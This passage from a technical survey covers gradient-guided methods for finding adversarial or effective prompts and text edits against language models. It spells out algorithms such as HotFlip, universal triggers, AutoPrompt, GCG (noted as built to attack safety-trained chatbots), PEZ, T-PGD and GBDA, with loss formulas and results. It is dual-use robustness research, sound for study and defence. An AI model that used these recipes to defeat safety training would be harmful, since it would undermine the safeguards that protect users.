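Training on text altered by HotFlip gave the lowest flip rate and the lowest error on ordinary text. The attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time, partly because the test version was stronger than the one used in training. To save time, the training version made all its changes at once after a single backward pass, while the test version used beam search.

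Word-level models proved much harder to attack than character-level ones. Against a sentiment classifier, HotFlip could replace a word only with one that was the same part of speech and had an embedding with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the original's. It could not replace common function words. Under these rules, one or two replacements fooled the classifier on just 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. In one negative review, replacing "good" with "terrific" flipped the prediction. A character-level model is easier to fool because it computes a vector for any string, including misspellings, and one typo can move that vector close to those of unrelated words.

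Gradients help less when the attacker will accept any error. In the translation experiments, an attack that changed a character in every word cut the BLEU score for French to 4.27 when it used gradients to choose the characters and to 6.98 when it chose them at random. Both scores indicate a nearly useless translation. The gap was much wider when the attacker had a specific goal, such as removing one word from the translation and leaving the rest intact.

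### Triggers that serve many inputs

Wallace and colleagues adapted the formula to triggers by averaging the gradient over a batch of examples. Their search for a sentiment trigger starts with "the the the". At each position, it lists the 20 words with the best estimates, computes the batch's true loss with each one, and keeps the best before moving to the next position. It then repeats the process with new batches. Testing several words per position worked much better than using only the word with the best estimate.

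This search produced the three-word trigger described earlier, which cut accuracy on positive reviews to 29.1%. Another trigger cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. One added word cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten cut it to 13%. Against a second classifier, which builds its word vectors from characters and context, a four-character string cut accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5%.

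For entailment, Wallace and colleagues searched for a single word to add to the start of the second sentence. They used the averaged gradients of two models to choose the words, then tested them on a third. Five words chosen against true entailments lowered the third model's accuracy by an average of 90 percentage points, slightly more than for the two models used in the search. Words chosen against neutral pairs lowered the three models' accuracy by 64 to 81 points on average, but words chosen against contradictions lowered it by only 8 to 19.

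Much of this pattern comes from the training data. In SNLI, the dataset used here, some words in the second sentence occur mostly with one label, and models learn to rely on them. Without any gradient search, Wallace and colleagues tried some of the words most strongly associated with "contradiction". Adding one of them, "tv", cut one model's accuracy on entailments to 1.45%. Contradictions were harder to flip, probably because models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't create that overlap.

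Word statistics were much less useful for question answering. Here the trigger contained a fixed false answer, and the attack succeeded if the model gave exactly that answer. Adding only "new york" to the start of a passage made one model give that answer to 16.9% of "where" questions. Surrounding it with words that often appear near such answers raised the rate to 19.9%, and surrounding it with words from the gradient search raised it to 46.7%. Beam search also helped considerably on this task but made little difference for classification.

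### AutoPrompt's candidate lists

The same search can also make a model more accurate. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searched for triggers that would get two masked language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify reviews without further training. The input is a review, the trigger and a gap. The search maximises the probability that the model fills the gap with a word associated with the correct label.

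At each step, AutoPrompt works on one position of the trigger. It estimates the effect of placing each token there on one batch of examples and lists the k best, with k between 10 and 100 in the sentiment experiments. It then measures the true effect of each listed token on a separate batch and keeps the best one. Using a separate batch makes it less likely that the chosen token works only on the examples used to make the list.

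On film reviews, the resulting triggers gave RoBERTa an accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. BERT reached 82.3% with the triggers and 63.2% with the handwritten prompt. Most of the triggers were strings of unrelated words and fragments, and Shin and colleagues list this lack of interpretability as a drawback. They also call the greedy search brittle.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

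AutoPrompt has to settle on a position before it tests any tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, compares swaps at different positions in the same step. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to attack safety-trained chatbots, and others have since used it for ordinary tasks. Ben-Tov and Sharif, who compared 14 search methods at equal compute, describe it as a subtle modification of AutoPrompt. It works as follows:

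1. Start with any prompt of n tokens.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient at every position.
3. For each position, list the k tokens with the best estimates.
4. Make B copies of the prompt. In each copy, pick a random position and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
5. Compute the true loss of every copy, and continue with the best one.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the loss is low enough or the budget runs out.

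In the version given in *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations* (Wang, Wang and Shang, 2025), the best copy replaces the current prompt even if the copy's loss is higher. The loss can therefore rise from one step to the next, so the attacker should save the best prompt found so far.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) uses k = 256 and B = 512. One step takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass, so 500 steps take 256,500 forward passes and 500 backward passes. A prompt of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000 has 640,000 possible swaps. The gradient narrows these to 5,120, of which each step tests at most 512. The table compares the compute needed for one step on a single example; searching over a batch multiplies this by the batch size.

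| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, greedy | 1 | 1 |
| Universal trigger, 3 words, 20 candidates each | 61 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt, 100 candidates | 101 | 1 |
| GCG, 512 copies | 513 | 1 |

The forward passes within a step are largely independent, so a graphics processor can run many of them at the same time.

Wang and colleagues used GCG to find helpful prompts for GPT-2 Large, with only 16 training examples per class. Accuracy reached 87.6% on film reviews and 75.9% on news topics. Their variant, SGCG, which adjusts a probability distribution over tokens, did better in 8 of 12 comparisons.

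GCG's results depend on the starting prompt. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) used GCG to reconstruct ordinary prompts from a model's answers to them. In 90% of cases, starting from GPT-4's guess at the prompt gave a better result than starting from arbitrary tokens. Results also vary between runs, because GCG picks its swaps at random. Cardoso and colleagues ran it repeatedly from the same prompt, and the best and worst runs typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, found that restarts of their trigger search all ended with a similar loss. Finding short triggers for a classifier may be an easier problem, with many good solutions.

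### Why the output is unreadable

The attack loss depends only on the victim's answer, so a sentence and a jumble that produce the same answer have the same loss, and jumbles vastly outnumber sentences. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) likewise explains that fluent text fills only a small part of the space of possible prompts and that nothing steers the search towards it. Replacing one token at a time makes fluent text even harder to find, because turning one phrase into another often requires several changes at once, and the versions in between may have a higher loss.

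Readable text may not be the best solution. Melamed and colleagues measured how far the answers to a reconstructed prompt differed from those to the original, with 0 meaning no difference. GPT-4 reconstructed "Name two ways to aerate soil" as "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which scored 19.4. GCG's version mixed "aerate soil" with unrelated word fragments and scored 3.7. The fragments affected the model's behaviour. Across the prompts tested, replacing a single token generally changed that behaviour more in GCG's prompts than in the originals.

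Unreadable text makes an attack easier to detect. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can catch the ungrammatical triggers found by earlier methods.

### Adding a fluency penalty or restricting the candidates

A fluency penalty adds a second term to the loss:

total = attack loss + λ · (average negative log-probability per token)

A language model supplies the probabilities, and the average is the logarithm of the text's perplexity. As with the distance penalty, a larger λ makes the search accept a higher attack loss, here in exchange for more fluent text.

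Greater fluency usually weakens the attack. When Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty, the prompts contained fewer strange tokens, but the prompts found without it matched the original prompt's behaviour better in 70% of cases. Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a penalty could help by steering the search away from poor solutions, and found that larger values of λ only made the results worse. At λ = 1, human raters did not find the prompts any easier to interpret either. Since the right λ is hard to know in advance, the method in *Fluent dreaming for language models* keeps several prompts with different values of λ and lets the user choose among them at the end.

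A penalty applied only when testing candidates also can't bring in a fluent token that never reached the shortlist. ADAPT, the method Cardoso and colleagues propose, therefore takes about half its swaps from the language model's predictions. It beat GCG on 70.4% of 486 internal features, though it also used a better starting prompt.

The attacker can instead restrict which tokens the search may use. Melamed and colleagues removed about 15,000 of 32,000 tokens, keeping only those that appeared in a collection of English text. The resulting prompts had fewer special characters and worked about as well as before. They were still hard to read, because restricting the vocabulary doesn't put the tokens in a sensible order.

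A tighter restriction makes the allowed replacements depend on the original token. Michel and colleagues tried two such rules on translation. The first allowed only the original token's ten nearest neighbours in embedding space, which are more likely to have a related meaning. The gradient estimates should also be more accurate for these tokens because they are closer to the original, and *GlitchMiner* (2024) limits its search to nearby tokens for this reason. The second rule allowed only typos made by swapping or repeating characters. The table gives the results for one French-to-English model. The similarity scores use chrF, which measures shared character sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

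| Allowed replacements | Similarity to the original input | Fall in translation score |
|---|---|---|
| Any token | 72.65 | 25.28% |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 76.54 | 18.63% |
| Typos | 87.99 | 17.85% |

Both rules reduced the attack's effect by more than a quarter. The typo rule raised similarity by 15 points, and the nearest-neighbour rule by only 4. The similarity measure favours typos, which leave most characters in place, but Michel and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human ratings of meaning better than the two alternatives they tested. Nearest neighbours can also differ in meaning. In one French example, the rule replaced "why" with "interrogate".

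## Searching in embedding space and projecting back to tokens

Gradient-guided replacement swaps one token for another at each step. A search can instead use ordinary gradient descent to move the prompt's vectors anywhere in embedding space, and convert them to tokens by projection. The quality of the resulting text depends largely on when the search projects the vectors.

### What projection discards

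As a formula, the projection of a vector e is:

Proj(e) = the token embedding v for which |v − e| is smallest

Suppose embeddings have only one dimension and the vocabulary has three tokens, at 0, 1 and 3. If each vector projects to the nearest token, the boundaries are at 0.5 and 2. Vectors at 0.6 and 1.9 therefore both project to the token at 1, even if the model responds to them very differently. In a real model, infinitely many vectors also project to each token. Some papers use the token with the highest dot product instead, which can change the result. The vector at 0.6 would then project to the token at 3, because its dot product is 1.8 with that token and only 0.6 with the token at 1.

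Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, report that projecting a trained soft prompt back to tokens loses all of its performance gain. They suggest two reasons. Token embeddings are sparse in a high-dimensional space, so a trained vector probably lies far from all of them. The model was also trained only on token embeddings, so its behaviour between them may be erratic.

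Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, trained soft prompts of 256 vectors to make a model behave like a version of itself that had been trained further. Across six models, 84% to 100% of the trained vectors were still nearest to the token they had started from. Yet in five of the models, most vectors had moved far from that token, with a median cosine similarity to it of only 0.25 to 0.34. In so many dimensions, a vector can move far from one token without coming close to another. Projecting such a prompt back to tokens therefore mostly returns the starting text, which contains nothing learned in training.

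There may be no short text that has the same effect as a given soft prompt. One soft prompt, which made a model check its intermediate results in mathematics, closed 86.8% of the gap between the model's next-token probabilities and those of a better-trained version. Written instructions to check the work closed at most 2.1% of the gap.

The nearest tokens can still hint at the task. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) found that a trained vector's five nearest neighbours tend to be closely related in meaning, and that the task's labels often appear among them. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, recovered more by training a language model to translate soft prompts into task descriptions. These descriptions, when used as prompts, kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average.

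### Prompt waywardness

A soft prompt's nearest tokens can also be thoroughly misleading. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, chose a text in advance, then looked for a soft prompt that projected to this text but performed a different task. Their search minimised:

task loss + γ · (average squared distance from the chosen text's embeddings)

They tested GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks with 62 chosen texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. With γ = 0.01, the search usually reproduced the chosen text almost word for word with little loss of accuracy. On film reviews, average accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.4% for soft prompts trained without the distance term, and the word-overlap score was 98%. The hardest task was sorting questions by the type of answer they need, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.0% and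 the overlap was 86%. In one case, a soft prompt that rated film reviews on a five-level scale projected to a line of code for keeping a number within a range. Its accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as that of a soft prompt trained without the distance term.

Accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average whether the chosen text correctly described the task or was irrelevant to it. The mismatch was easier to produce in larger models, with accuracy on film reviews falling by 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest. It was harder to produce with very short prompts, and the overlap score stayed below 60% at four tokens.

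Khashabi and colleagues explain the result by noting that even a narrow region around a token contains infinitely many vectors, and that the model's many layers can turn small differences between them into very different outputs. The experiment shows that misleading soft prompts exist, but it does not show that ordinary training produces them. However, the vectors that Zhang and colleagues trained also stayed nearest to largely uninformative tokens.

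A low loss at a soft prompt is no evidence of a low loss at its projection, so the search has to compute the loss on the projected tokens. Adding a penalty that makes the projected text fluent doesn't solve the problem, because the search can still find an effective vector that projects to fluent but ineffective text.

### Projecting after every update

One way to achieve this is to project after every gradient step, so that the next step starts from real tokens:

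e ← Proj(e − η · g)

Here g is the gradient of the loss at e, and η is the step size. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the search starts at the token at 0, with a gradient of −1 and a step size of 0.2. The update moves the vector to 0.2, and projection returns it to 0. Later updates repeat this, so the search never reaches the token at 1. Leaving 0 takes a step larger than 0.5, but a step of 3 would skip over the token at 1.

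FluentPrompt, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, adds random noise to each update:

e ← Proj(e − η · g + √(2ηβ) · z)

Each component of z is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise level β falls from 1 to 0.0001 during the search. This combination of gradient steps and noise comes from Langevin dynamics, a method for drawing varied samples that tend to have a low loss. In the example, the noise term starts at about 0.63z, and the vector passes 0.5 whenever z is above 0.47, which happens in about 32% of attempts. By the end, the noise term is about 0.006z, so the vector effectively stays at its token.

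FluentPrompt also adds a fluency penalty to the loss:

total = (1 − λ) · task loss + λ · fluency loss

The fluency loss is the negative log-probability of the prompt's tokens under the same language model that receives the prompt.

In these experiments, FluentPrompt and PEZ, the next method, search for prompts that help a model classify text correctly, not for attacks. An attacker could use the same updates with an attack loss, but the accuracies below do not show what the flip rate would be. The prompts are also separate from the input, so the experiments do not test whether a search could rewrite a review while keeping its meaning.

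GPT-2 Large classified 66.5% of film reviews correctly without a tuned prompt. A five-token prompt found by projecting after every step, without noise or a fluency penalty, raised this to 87.6% but had a perplexity above a million. One of FluentPrompt's prompts, which named the director Stanley Kubrick and his film *The Shining*, had an accuracy of 87.5% and a perplexity of 13.1.

That prompt is much more readable than most. The table shows the average natural logarithm of perplexity for ten-token prompts with and without the fluency penalty. The penalty's weight is λ = 0.003, the best of those Shi and colleagues tried.

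| Task | Accuracy, no penalty → penalty | Log perplexity, no penalty → penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87.55% → 88.86% | 13.75 → 9.86 |
| Product reviews | 75.31% → 86.37% | 14.32 → 10.44 |
| News topics | 74.56% → 76.43% | 15.04 → 10.13 |

For film reviews, this corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 940,000 to 19,000, which is still far from ordinary English. The rise in accuracy is more surprising, since the penalties that Melamed and Cardoso and their colleagues tried generally made prompts less effective. Prompts containing words from the subject area worked well in these experiments, so a slight push towards real phrases may have helped the search find them.

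The noise had less effect, making the prompts somewhat more varied but not consistently better. The best film-review prompt scored 89.6% with noise and 90.2% without it, while the best product-review prompt scored 88.7% with noise and 87.7% without it.

Many of the good sentiment prompts contained negative words such as "disappointing". Shi and colleagues found that effective prompts tend to correct the model's initial preference for certain labels. Classifications tended to be more accurate when the model divided its probability more evenly between the labels before seeing a real input, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.75. An adversarial trigger would instead have to tilt the model towards a wrong label. It would have to do so less directly if it could not contain sentiment words, as in Wallace and colleagues' experiments.

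### PEZ keeps a continuous copy

Projecting after every step throws away all movement that does not reach a new token. PEZ, the method that Wen and colleagues propose, saves this movement in a continuous copy of the prompt and uses the projected tokens only to compute the gradient:

1. Choose random tokens and set the continuous copy P to their embeddings.
2. Take a batch of examples.
3. Project the copy to get real tokens: P′ = Proj(P).
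4. Compute the loss with P′ in the prompt, and its gradient g at P′.
5. Update the copy, not the tokens: P ← P − η · g.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.
7. Return Proj(P).

The table shows both schedules on the one-dimensional example, with a gradient of −1 and a step size of 0.2.

| Update | Projecting every time | PEZ's continuous copy | PEZ's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
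| 1 | 0.2, projected to 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2, projected to 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2, projected to 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

After three updates, the copy has crossed the boundary at 0.5, so PEZ switches to the token at 1 and uses the gradient there. If this gradient is also −1, the copy needs eight more updates to pass 2, at which point PEZ switches to the token at 3. If it is +1, the next update moves the copy back to 0.4, PEZ returns to the token at 0, and the search alternates between these two tokens. The last prompt is then not necessarily the best. In their main comparison, Wen and colleagues check the prompt on held-out examples every 100 steps to decide when to stop.

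The idea comes from work on neural networks whose weights can take only a few values. Researchers found that rounding the weights after every training step gave worse results than keeping precise weights throughout training and rounding them only to compute the output.

PEZ needs one forward and one backward pass per batch, while a GCG step needs 513 forward passes for a single example. PEZ needs fewer passes because it doesn't test candidates, so it switches to a new token without checking that the token lowers the loss. It also computes the gradient at the projected embeddings but applies it to the continuous ones, and the two can be far apart.

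Wen and colleagues' learning rates fit the example. They used 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for PEZ but 1, 3 and 10 for the methods that project after every step. They also found that the rates that work for FluentPrompt vary considerably between models.

### How well PEZ's prompts work

Wen and colleagues tuned ten-token prompts for GPT-2 Large on the same three tasks. All the hard-prompt methods used a fluency weight of 0.003 unless the table indicates otherwise.

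| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection after every step, no noise | 87.56% | 74.36% | 87.75% |
| FluentPrompt | 88.33% | 74.62% | 87.42% |
| PEZ without fluency term | 88.12% | 77.06% | 87.70% |
| PEZ with fluency term | 88.05% | 76.94% | 87.78% |
| Soft prompt | 93.35% | 92.76% | 94.65% |

PEZ clearly beat the other hard-prompt methods only on news topics, where it led by about two points. The fluency term made almost no difference on any task. All the hard prompts scored 5 to 18 points below the soft prompts, so keeping a continuous copy does not close the projection gap.

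The gap was smaller when training data were scarce. With two examples per news topic, three-token PEZ prompts with the fluency term averaged 70.93%, compared with 74.92% for soft prompts and 58.34% for the fixed template alone. With four examples per topic, PEZ reached 74.15% and soft prompts 79.93%. Soft prompts apparently need more data to benefit fully from having fewer constraints.

Unlike these soft prompts, hard prompts can also be used on other models. For each method, Wen and colleagues took the five best film-review prompts found on GPT-2 Large and tested them on four larger models. The table shows average accuracy, with parameter counts in brackets.

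| Model | Template only | FluentPrompt | PEZ without fluency term | PEZ with fluency term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.3 billion) | 73.85% | 78.53% | 77.80% | 79.72% |
| T5-LM-XL (3 billion) | 52.75% | 55.64% | 61.12% | 63.30% |
| OPT (2.7 billion) | 72.48% | 70.39% | 76.93% | 77.18% |
| OPT (6.7 billion) | 58.72% | 61.74% | 71.72% | 72.39% |

The PEZ prompts helped every model, and the larger OPT model gained nearly 14 points. The fluency term improved the result each time, but only by 0.3 to 2.2 points, less than the standard errors. Its effect was larger for news prompts moved to GPT-2 XL, where accuracy was 67.59% with the term and 59.45% without it. But the standard deviation without it was 8.63 points, so a few poor prompts could explain much of the difference.

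The fluency term did not make the prompts grammatical. Wen and colleagues describe the prompts from every method as incoherent English, but with relevant words in it. In their few-shot news experiments, for example, some prompts included "BBC".

PEZ can also fail to produce any improvement. Patel and colleagues used it with T5-small, a much smaller model, to answer yes-or-no questions about short passages. The best of five PEZ runs scored 38%, the same as with no prompt, while the best soft prompt scored 62%. These two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the soft prompt had switched the model from always answering "no" to always answering "yes". If so, PEZ missed even a very simple improvement.

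### Projection in attacks on translation

*TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) uses this approach to attack translation systems, changing a sentence so that the system translates it badly. It combines several loss terms with a gradient projection step, and uses a language model's embeddings to keep the new sentence fluent and close in meaning to the original. It improved on earlier attacks in success rate, similarity and fluency, according to both automatic measures and human judges. Some of its sentences also misled translation systems that were not used in the search.

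### T-PGD and decoding in context

Nearest-neighbour projection converts each vector to a token without considering the surrounding words. *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents T-PGD, an attack that uses a masked language model for the conversion instead. The model's final layer can turn internal vectors back into tokens. Because the earlier layers have already combined information from the whole sentence, the choice of each word can depend on the words around it.

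T-PGD needs white-box access only to a surrogate, here a BERT model. The victim returns only labels. The attack on one text works as follows:

1. Hide one random word, look up the embeddings of the text, and add a small random perturbation δ.
2. Run the perturbed embeddings through the first m layers of the surrogate.
3. Use the masked language model's final layer to decode the result into a candidate text.
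4. If the candidate is new and more similar to the original than all earlier candidates, send it to the victim.
5. Stop if the victim's label changes, the similarity is above a threshold and the text contains no antonyms of the original words.
6. Otherwise, compute the gradient g of the surrogate's loss with respect to δ, update δ, and return to step 2. After a set number of updates, start again from step 1.

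The update has a fixed length α in the direction that raises the loss of the correct answer:

δ ← δ + α · g / |g|

If δ grows beyond a maximum size ε, the attack resets it. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, a standard attack on image classifiers. "Projected" refers to this size limit, not to finding the nearest token.

Like PEZ, T-PGD accumulates small embedding updates until they change a word, but it computes the gradient at the perturbed embeddings rather than at the decoded text. The gradient can therefore be misleading, as prompt waywardness suggests, although the victim model's output on the decoded text still determines whether the attack has succeeded.

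A second loss term rewards perturbations from which the decoder can still recover the original text. Against a BERT victim on film-review sentences, removing this term raised the flip rate from 97% to 100%, but similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.79 and perplexity rose by 876 instead of 344. Decoding from later layers similarly gives texts closer to the original but fewer flips.

Yuan and colleagues attacked four victim models, BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet, with 1,000 correctly classified texts per task. They measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder and perplexity with GPT-2. The table shows the range across the four models for T-PGD and BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack also uses a masked language model to suggest words, but it needs the victim's scores.

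| Task | Attack | Flip rate | Similarity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | T-PGD | 93.6–97.3% | 0.89–0.92 | 291–344 |
| | BERT-Attack | 90.4–97.3% | 0.79–0.88 | 348–388 |
| Entailment | T-PGD | 93.6–94.7% | 0.90–0.93 | 260–504 |
| | BERT-Attack | 82.1–91.3% | 0.79–0.89 | 456–10,957 |
| News topics | T-PGD | 94.1–99.3% | 0.75–0.89 | 261–625 |
| | BERT-Attack | 81.3–91.5% | 0.81–0.86 | 241–431 |

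T-PGD had a higher flip rate than BERT-Attack against every victim, though by only 0.03 points for XLNet on film reviews. Its similarity scores were also higher, except on news texts with BERT as the victim, where it scored 0.75 against BERT-Attack's 0.84 and raised perplexity by 625 compared with 431. Yuan and colleagues' own results do not fully support their claim that T-PGD has the lowest perplexity on entailment and news. The attack by Guo and colleagues, which optimises a probability distribution over tokens, raised the perplexity of news texts by only 55 to 109, but it flipped 67% to 78% of the answers.

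The examples in the paper vary widely in quality. In one entailment example, the attack changes only the final full stop, replacing it with an inverted exclamation mark. In a news story about music downloads, the attack replaces "ipod owners" with an unrelated name, which makes the sentence hard to follow.

Three people judged 100 original film-review sentences and 100 texts from each of the two attacks. They gave the correct label to 92% of the originals, 68% of T-PGD's texts and 48% of BERT-Attack's. If 68% is typical, T-PGD's valid flip rate on film reviews is about 65%, rather than the reported 94% to 97%, though this estimate is rough because the judges also mislabelled some originals. The problem does not show in the similarity score, which is about 0.9. On a five-point scale for grammar and fluency, T-PGD's texts scored 3.52, BERT-Attack's 3.41 and the originals 4.63. Yuan and colleagues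 did not run this human evaluation for entailment or news.

Decoding alone causes some of the flips. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient with random noise of the same mean and variance, the attack still flipped 47% to 57% of film-review predictions, with a similarity of 0.79 to 0.84. The gradient therefore accounts for somewhat less than half of the flips, and it also keeps the texts closer to the originals.

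In a test on XLNet, T-PGD changed fewer words than the other attacks (14.8%, compared with 23.8% for BERT-Attack) but used more queries (211 per text, compared with 67). With a lower step limit, it used about 90 queries and still flipped 89% of the predictions. The surrogate does not have to be trained on the victim's training data. Against BERT, the flip rate was 93.3% with a surrogate trained on longer film reviews from another dataset and 96.4% with one trained on Amazon product reviews, compared with 97.0% with one trained on the same data as the victim. Only 45% of the texts that T-PGD made for BERT also fooled RoBERTa, so the attack is much weaker without queries to guide the search.

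## Optimising a probability distribution over tokens

A search can adjust the probability of each token at each position and draw the text from those probabilities. Probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. A projection method, by contrast, finds a useful vector and then looks for a token to replace it. Yang, Chen and colleagues described attacks on text classifiers in probabilistic terms in 2018, and Guo and colleagues introduced GBDA, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack, in 2021.

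### A score for every token at every position

GBDA rewrites one text at a time. Its matrix of scores has a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns each row into probabilities. For a text of 40 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, the matrix has about two million scores. Guo and colleagues call this many excessive, since most successful attacks change only a few tokens.

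At the start, each original token has a score of 12 or 15 and every other token has a score of 0. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a score of 15 gives the original token a probability of 98.5%, so a draw from the starting matrix changes 0.6 of the 40 tokens on average. A score of 12 gives it a probability of only 76%, so a draw changes about nine tokens.

To compute a gradient, GBDA feeds the victim a weighted average of token embeddings at each position:

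e(π) = Σ πⱼ · e(j)

Here πⱼ is the weight of token j and e(j) is its embedding. In the one-dimensional example with tokens at 0, 1 and 3, weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give a vector at about 0.51. Unlike a soft prompt, this average always stays within the region between the token embeddings, but it is not a token unless nearly all the weight is on one of them.

### Temperature and random draws

A temperature T controls how concentrated the weights are. The softmax divides each score s by T before exponentiating:

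πⱼ = exp(sⱼ / T) / Σ exp(sᵥ / T)

The table shows the weights for three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | almost 0 |

A low temperature alone would favour the first token every time. To try other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, GBDA adds random noise g to each score, computed from a random number u between 0 and 1:

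g = −log(−log u)

Choosing the token with the highest total then selects each token with exactly its softmax probability at temperature 1. This is the Gumbel-max trick. If the three random numbers are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, the noise is −0.19, 2.25 and 0.37, and the totals are 1.81, 3.25 and 0.37. The second token is selected, which happens in 24% of draws.

Choosing the highest total has no useful gradient, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the choice the same. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) replaces this step with a softmax of the noisy scores. In the example, the second token's weight is 0.77 at temperature 1 and almost exactly 1 at temperature 0.1. The noise does not depend on the scores, so the gradient can pass through the draw to the matrix.

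A low temperature brings the draws close to real tokens but makes the gradient erratic. Without noise, the first token's weight in the example rises with its score at a rate of 0.22 at temperature 1, but only 0.0005 at temperature 0.1. If noise makes the top two scores equal, the rate at temperature 0.1 rises to 2.5. Most draws therefore give almost no gradient, and a few give a very large one. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) explains that the gradient is also biased, because it is exact for the averaged vectors but only approximate for real tokens. Lower temperatures tend to reduce the gradient's bias but increase its variance.

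The GBDA code in Facebook's *whitebox_attack.py* leaves the temperature at the library's default of 1. At that temperature, a sample is close to a real token only when one token's score is much higher than the others, as the original token's is at the start.

### The three-part objective

GBDA minimises the average of this total over its draws:

total = margin loss + λ_lm · NLL + λ_sim · (1 − R)

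Once the wrong label leads by the margin κ, the margin loss is zero and has no gradient. Updates then improve only fluency and similarity until the lead falls below κ again.

NLL is a fluency penalty, the negative log-likelihood of the text under a language model. For a mixture of tokens, it is the weighted average of their individual values. A larger weight λ_lm pushes the search towards more predictable text, and Guo and colleagues set it to 1. They compared attacks with and without the penalty on a news story about Turkey's talks to join the European Union. With the penalty, the attack replaced "European" with "eurozone" and one mention of "Turkey" with "Barcelona". Without it, the attack joined word fragments into nonsense. Both versions changed the predicted topic from world news to business.

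The published formula sums the NLL over all positions, but Facebook's code averages it. With a sum, a long text would have a much larger fluency penalty than a short one for the same λ_lm.

R is BERTScore recall, weighted so that rare words count more than common ones. The weight λ_sim sets how strongly the search favours staying close to the original text. Guo and colleagues chose values between 20 and 200 on held-out data. At λ_sim = 100, a fall in R from 0.95 to 0.90 adds 5 to the total loss. With κ = 5, the margin loss is also 5 when the right and wrong labels are tied, and it reaches zero when the wrong label leads by 5. Starting from a tie, the fall in R is therefore worthwhile only if it gives the wrong label a lead of nearly 5.

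The victim and the language model receive the same mixtures of tokens, so both must use the same vocabulary. This is easy for GPT-2. BERT does not predict text from left to right, so Guo and colleagues trained a separate language model with BERT's tokenizer.

### From probabilities to a tested text

The whole attack on one text works as follows:

1. Set the scores so that the original tokens are much more likely than the others.
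2. Make ten draws from the Gumbel-softmax, each a sequence of weighted averages.
3. Compute the three terms for each draw and the gradient of their average.
4. Update all the scores, and repeat from step 2 until there have been 100 updates.
5. Add new noise to the final scores and take the highest-scoring token at each position.
6. Write these tokens out as text, tokenise it again and send it to the victim.
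7. If the label is still correct, return to step 5, up to 100 times.

Steps 5 to 7 are necessary because the search never tested the final text. A low loss on averaged vectors does not guarantee a low loss on real tokens. GBDA also draws each position independently. If the first of two positions is evenly split between "New" and "Los", and the second between "York" and "Angeles", half the draws will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Finally, the tokenizer may split the written text into different tokens from those drawn, as in the "juicy" example.

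Repeated draws also make the attack look more reliable than a typical single draw. If only 5% of draws fool the victim, 100 draws will include at least one success 99.4% of the time. GBDA keeps the first success, not the most similar or fluent one. Guo and colleagues note that an attacker could filter out unnatural texts at this stage, but they did not.

Optimisation takes 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes through the victim, in batches of ten, plus the same number through the language model. The attack takes about 20 seconds per text, roughly as long as BERT-Attack. Unlike greedy token replacement, GBDA can change the scores at every position in each update. However, it cannot insert or delete tokens, which can make its texts less natural. *SPARTA* (2025) reports the same limit after adapting GBDA to image segmentation. *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language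 Models* (2025) uses GBDA's token distribution and fluency term to alter questions about images.

### White-box results

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen texts per task. The table shows each victim's accuracy before and after the attack, with the average cosine similarity from the Universal Sentence Encoder in brackets. The XLM model used here was trained on English and German.

| Task | BERT | XLM | GPT-2 |
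|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 99.2% → 7.1% (0.80) | 99.1% → 7.6% (0.80) | 99.2% → 5.2% (0.91) |
| AG News (news topics) | 95.1% → 3.5% (0.80) | 94.4% → 5.4% (0.87) | 94.8% → 6.6% (0.90) |
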